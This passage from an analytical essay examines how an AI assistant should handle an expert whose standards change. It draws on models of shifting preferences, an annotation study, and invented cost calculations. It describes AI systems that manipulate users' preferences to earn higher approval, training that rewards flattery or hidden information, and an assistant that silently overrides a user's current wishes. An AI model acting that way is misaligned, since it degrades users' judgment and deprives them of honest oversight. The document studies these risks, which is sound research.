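Holding the earlier standard protects people who had no say in the change, such as those the editor quotes. It also protects her own aims if she still cares about accuracy and has merely slipped. But the assistant would be relying on its earlier understanding of her over what she does now, probably without telling her. Doing this silently can make a lapse worse. If the assistant corrects misquotations in the background, the articles stay accurate, nobody complains, and she has more reason to think the clips were unnecessary. When she then edits an article without the assistant, nobody will check the quotations. An agent that holds an earlier standard should therefore say so.

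Flagging leaves the decision with the editor and may tell her something she hadn't noticed. Keswani and colleagues suggest a similar approach for participants in a kidney study who seemed to prefer weighing many facts but answered inconsistently. An AI system could follow their current preferences and point out the inconsistencies to them.

Questions take up attention, though. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* cites research showing that people's performance on a task depends on when an interruption comes, so a question on press night disrupts the editor's work more than the same question the next morning. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) adds that when several tasks share one human, a question about one task uses up attention that another may need. An assistant that flags every small change will also teach the editor to dismiss its flags, much as Banja's operating-room staff silenced their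 alarms. If she clicks "yes, that's fine" without reading, the result is worse than not having asked, because the assistant has a record of her approving a change she never considered and may treat the matter as closed.

### Earlier, current and later standards in one model

Carroll and colleagues show how hard it is to state a general rule for serving someone whose standards change. They start from the *Markov decision process*, the usual mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step. It has a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for how each action changes the situation, and a *reward function* that scores each step. The agent looks for the course of action with the highest expected total score.

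Their *dynamic reward Markov decision process* has a set of reward functions instead of one. The person holds one of these functions at each moment, and the agent's actions can change which one she holds. Each function can also score steps taken while she holds a different one. The editor as she was last year, for example, would have had a view on how the assistant should treat her if she ever stopped caring about the clips. The total is

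total score = sum over all steps of R_θ(situation, action, next situation)

where θ says whose reward function to use. Nothing in the model says which θ to choose. If no course of action is best by every function the person could come to hold, Carroll and colleagues call the problem *normatively ambiguous*.

The first example is Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his ordinary frame of mind, Bob scores doing nothing at 10 and seeing a conspiracy theory at −100. Seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores seeing another conspiracy theory at 100 and doing nothing at −100. If the system then does nothing, he returns to his ordinary frame of mind. The table gives the totals for ten steps, starting with Bob in his ordinary frame of mind.

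| Whose scores count | Never show conspiracy theories | Always show them | What the system would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start (earlier standard) | 100 | −1,000 | Never show them |
| Bob as he is at each step (current standard) | 100 | 800 | Always show them |
| Bob as he is at the end (later standard) | 100 | 1,000 | Always show them |

A system that serves Bob's current standard does best here by changing him. It scores −100 once and 100 at every step afterwards, so from the third step its total is higher than if it had left him alone. Recommender systems trained on clicks come close to this objective. Serving the later standard is worse still, because there is no initial loss to recover. Even with a single step, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist scores 100, against 10 for leaving him alone. Carroll and colleagues compare this with the common method of training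 chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers, which can reward flattery or hiding information if that wins the rater over.

Holding the earlier standard gives the answer most people would want for Bob, but only because he started in his ordinary frame of mind. If he had started as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one, and if he stopped being one, it would lead him back. A snapshot model carries the same risk. Retraining it periodically may not help, since someone who has been kept in one frame of mind may ask to stay there.

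Holding to the earlier standard can also make a person miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if poetry won't make him happy. Once he becomes a poet, he hates it. An assistant that served his earlier ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would now score every step at −10.

### Why the same model can call for opposite answers

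Carroll and colleagues then describe a second case with the same scores and effects of actions as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. She doesn't want the nudge, but after exercising she is glad of it and wants more nudges, even when she is tired. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone, but no rule based only on the scores can give both answers.

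Those numbers could also describe the editor's case. She dislikes leaving out the clips at first, then gets used to it and prefers it. The model would look the same whether she got used to it because deadlines wore her down or because she learned that the transcripts were accurate.

Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument partly depends on the model missing information, but they doubt that designers could ever include everything relevant. That doubt is fair in Bob's case, since he may want different things from life in his two frames of mind. An expert's case is often easier. If the editor wanted accurate quotations last year and still does, her old and new practices differ mainly over a fact, the error rate of the transcripts, which someone can measure. In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues mention an objective that would suit this case. It scores each step as the person would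 if her beliefs were correct. It would not help if she had stopped caring about accuracy.

### What to do when the agent is unsure

Carroll and colleagues assume that the agent knows every reward function the person could hold, so they don't model doubt about whether a standard has changed. Their most cautious objective still suggests that an agent should take a course of action only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing on every reward function the person could come to hold. Among the courses that pass, the agent picks one that no alternative beats on one function without scoring lower on another. This prevents the agent from harming any version of the person, but it also rules out most other actions, and for both Bob and Diana it leaves only doing nothing.

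*Constructive Alignment* objects that such a rule would often recommend inaction in real situations. It is also unclear what inaction would mean for an expert's assistant. If the assistant has spent years preparing clips for an editor, stopping would be a change, but continuing would hold her to her old standard.

*Constructive Alignment* instead proposes limits on how an AI system may change a person. The system should not set her immediate wants against her deeper values, shift her preferences too far or too fast, or make her factual beliefs less accurate, and she should endorse the result when she looks back. When the system is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open rather than commit her to its guess. For example, the editor's assistant could stop lining up the clips but keep saving the recordings so that she can return to them.

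The scheme's weak point is that it relies on the person's endorsement at the end, when a system that had changed her enough could obtain it, as Bob's did. The limit on how far she may shift is supposed to prevent this, but the paper doesn't specify how large that limit should be, and nobody has yet tested the scheme on real users.

In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to choose which reply they would want from an assistant, where each reply used a different strategy. Three annotators read each of 500 dialogues in five languages. In some dialogues the user's preference was established, in others it had become uncertain, and in others newer evidence had replaced it.

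| What the assistant does | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on the known preference | 90.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Asks for missing information | 2.4% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Checks whether the preference still holds | 2.0% | 28.4% | 24.6% |
| Offers options without committing | 4.0% | 26.6% | 23.0% |
| Updates to the new preference | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26.2% |

When the preference was uncertain, people chose asking, checking or offering options 82% of the time. More surprisingly, they also chose one of these three replies about two-thirds of the time when the preference had been revised. Even with good evidence of a change, people mostly didn't want the assistant to adopt it without saying anything.

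Dey and colleagues tested eight language models, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7. The models mainly acted on the known preference in 59% of replies when that preference was uncertain and in 52% when it had been revised. They usually recognised a suitable reply when choosing from four, and they carried out a strategy 95% of the time when told which one to use, but they failed at choosing the strategy unprompted. Newer models may do better, and the researchers improved four smaller models with targeted training.

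The annotators judged AI-written conversations about matters such as a taste for savoury food. An expert who answers such questions all day may be less patient. In this study, "revised" also means only that newer evidence has replaced the old preference, so the term would include an eroded standard.

### Changes the agent has caused

An agent has particular reason to doubt a change that it may have caused. Carroll and colleagues consider a simple case in which a person can make one permanent switch from one reward function to another. They prove that an agent maximising her current approval does best by causing the switch, provided it plans far enough ahead and can earn a higher average score after the switch than it ever could without it. An assistant trained on the editor's approval could gain in the same way if she became easier to please, even if nobody designed it to lower her standards.

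One remedy is to score the agent's work by the standards the editor would have held without it. But no one can observe those standards, and the agent would get no credit for improvements it helped her make, such as finding missing rules, as an EvalGen participant did while grading. *Constructive Alignment* allows a more lenient comparison in education, where designers might compare a system's influence with a human tutor's.

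It seems sensible for an agent to flag a change sooner if it may have influenced that change, though its possible influence is not proof of erosion.

### A decision with invented costs

Suppose that learning an erosion as the editor's standard would cost 100, blocking a revision would cost 20, and asking her would cost 3. The numbers are invented and cover a year's work. If *p* is the probability of erosion, the expected costs are

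following = 100*p*

holding = 20(1 − *p*)

asking = 3

The last line assumes that she always answers correctly and that the assistant then does the right thing. Following has the lowest expected loss when 100*p* is below 3, or *p* is below 0.03. Holding has the lowest expected loss when 20(1 − *p*) is below 3, or *p* is above 0.85. Between those values, the assistant should ask. *Value of Information* (2026) gives the general rule that an agent should ask only when the expected gain from the answer exceeds the loss from asking.

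When the assistant estimated the probability of erosion, *p*, at 74%, the expected loss was 5.2 from holding and 3 from asking, so it should ask. After the editor did well on articles with known misquotations, the estimate fell to 22%. Asking now lowers the expected loss by much more, because following would have an expected loss of 22 and holding 15.6. If the assistant can't ask, it should hold whenever *p* is above one-sixth, even though a revision may then be nearly five times as likely as an erosion.

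The stakes also affect whether asking is best. If the new practice will last five years, the loss from either mistake is five times as large while the loss from asking is still 3, so asking is best at probabilities from 0.006 to 0.97. If the losses from the mistakes are only 10 and 2, asking is never best. An assistant that applied this rule would ask the editor about quotations but not about commas.

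### When the answer may be wrong

Experts can defend a lapse in good faith or disown a good change, so the answer will sometimes mislead the assistant. If it is wrong with probability *e* in either case, and the assistant acts on it anyway,

asking = 3 + *e* × [100*p* + 20(1 − *p*)]

| Chance that the answer is right | Ask when *p* is between |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.03 and 0.85 |
| 90% | 0.05 and 0.54 |
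| 80% | 0.08 and 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.12 and 0.25 |
| 59% or less | Never |

The range of starting estimates at which asking is worthwhile shrinks mostly from the top. If the expert's answer is right 90% of the time, an assistant that starts out 74% confident that the change is erosion should keep the earlier standard without asking, because the risk of a mistaken "yes, I meant to" outweighs the chance of discovering a revision.

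The two kinds of wrong answer are not equally harmful. If 30% of experts whose standards have eroded defend the change, and those with good reason always say so, the assistant should ask when the probability of erosion is between 0.04 and 0.34. If instead 30% of experts disown a good change, and those whose standards have eroded always admit it, the range is 0.08 to 0.79. Under these assumptions, wording the question so that it doesn't invite the editor to defend herself matters more than sparing her unnecessary doubt.

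A check that takes more effort than a question can also have a lower expected loss. Suppose *p* = 0.5 and 30% of experts whose standards have eroded defend the change when asked. The expected loss is then 10 for holding the earlier standard and 18 for asking. Giving the editor articles with known misquotations might add a loss of 6 for the test itself and be right 95% of the time, for a total expected loss of 9, so the assistant should test her work.

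### What shifts the costs

A mistake does less harm if it is easy to undo. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an assistant that weighs asking against acting, and acting may be best when the user can correct it afterwards. If the magazine could fix misquotations online and the harm from learning an erosion fell to 30, the editor's assistant could follow her up to *p* = 0.10. But this works only if someone notices the mistake. The Bedford pilots had no chance to correct theirs, and a misquoted person who never reads the article won't ask for a correction.

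*When Should AI Agents Ask?* points out that an agent can keep working while it waits for an answer. During that time, the editor's assistant should usually keep checking, because that choice is easier to reverse. The editor can drop an unnecessary check tomorrow, but she can't recall a printed magazine. The assistant should also choose a good time to ask, since *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) counts the interruption as a drawback of asking.

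Adopting an eroded standard is a worse mistake when it could harm other people, and an unreliable answer from the expert is then much less useful. Suppose the loss from that mistake is 1,000 instead of 100, as it might be for a surgeon's assistant, and the surgeon's answer is right 90% of the time. The assistant should ask only if the probability of erosion is between about 0.006 and 0.13. Above that, the surgeon's word is not enough, and the assistant should hold the earlier standard and seek outcome data or a second opinion.

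Sometimes the expert has no authority to change the standard. The Bedford pilots could not waive the manufacturer's control check, and an editor can't waive the law of defamation. The agent can ask such an expert whether she departed from the standard deliberately, but even a deliberate departure isn't permissible. The agent should keep to the standard in its own work, tell her so, and suggest that she take any objection to whoever is responsible for the standard.

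The rule may still be wrong, as some hospitals' restrictions on simple mastectomy probably were. An expert who challenges a rule openly lets others check whether she is right, and an agent can help her gather the evidence.

### Keeping both standards on file

In many jobs the agent can keep a record of both standards. The editor's assistant can store the old standard, with its dates and the editor's reasons, alongside the new practice, and label each article "Quotations checked against transcripts. Recordings not opened." The editor sees this without having to be asked a separate question, and the managing editor can see what was done. The label also keeps the assistant from implying that an article met the old standard when it didn't.

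The assistant could also keep applying the old standard to a sample. Comparing one quotation in ten with the recording would mean checking 40 of the 400 she handles in a year. If the transcripts garbled 3% of quotations, the assistant would have about a 70% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.97⁴⁰). Following her completely would produce no such evidence, and checking every quotation could delay every article. As long as the sampling causes no delays, it could be acceptable to the editor both as she was last year and as she is now, so it might pass even the cautious test that left Bob's system with nothing to do.

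Labels have the same weakness as flags, because people stop reading one that appears on every article. It would help to show the label only when the check differs from what the reader would expect. Some work also can't meet two standards at once. A surgeon either removes the lymph nodes or leaves them, so an agent helping her plan the operation has to prepare for one or the other.
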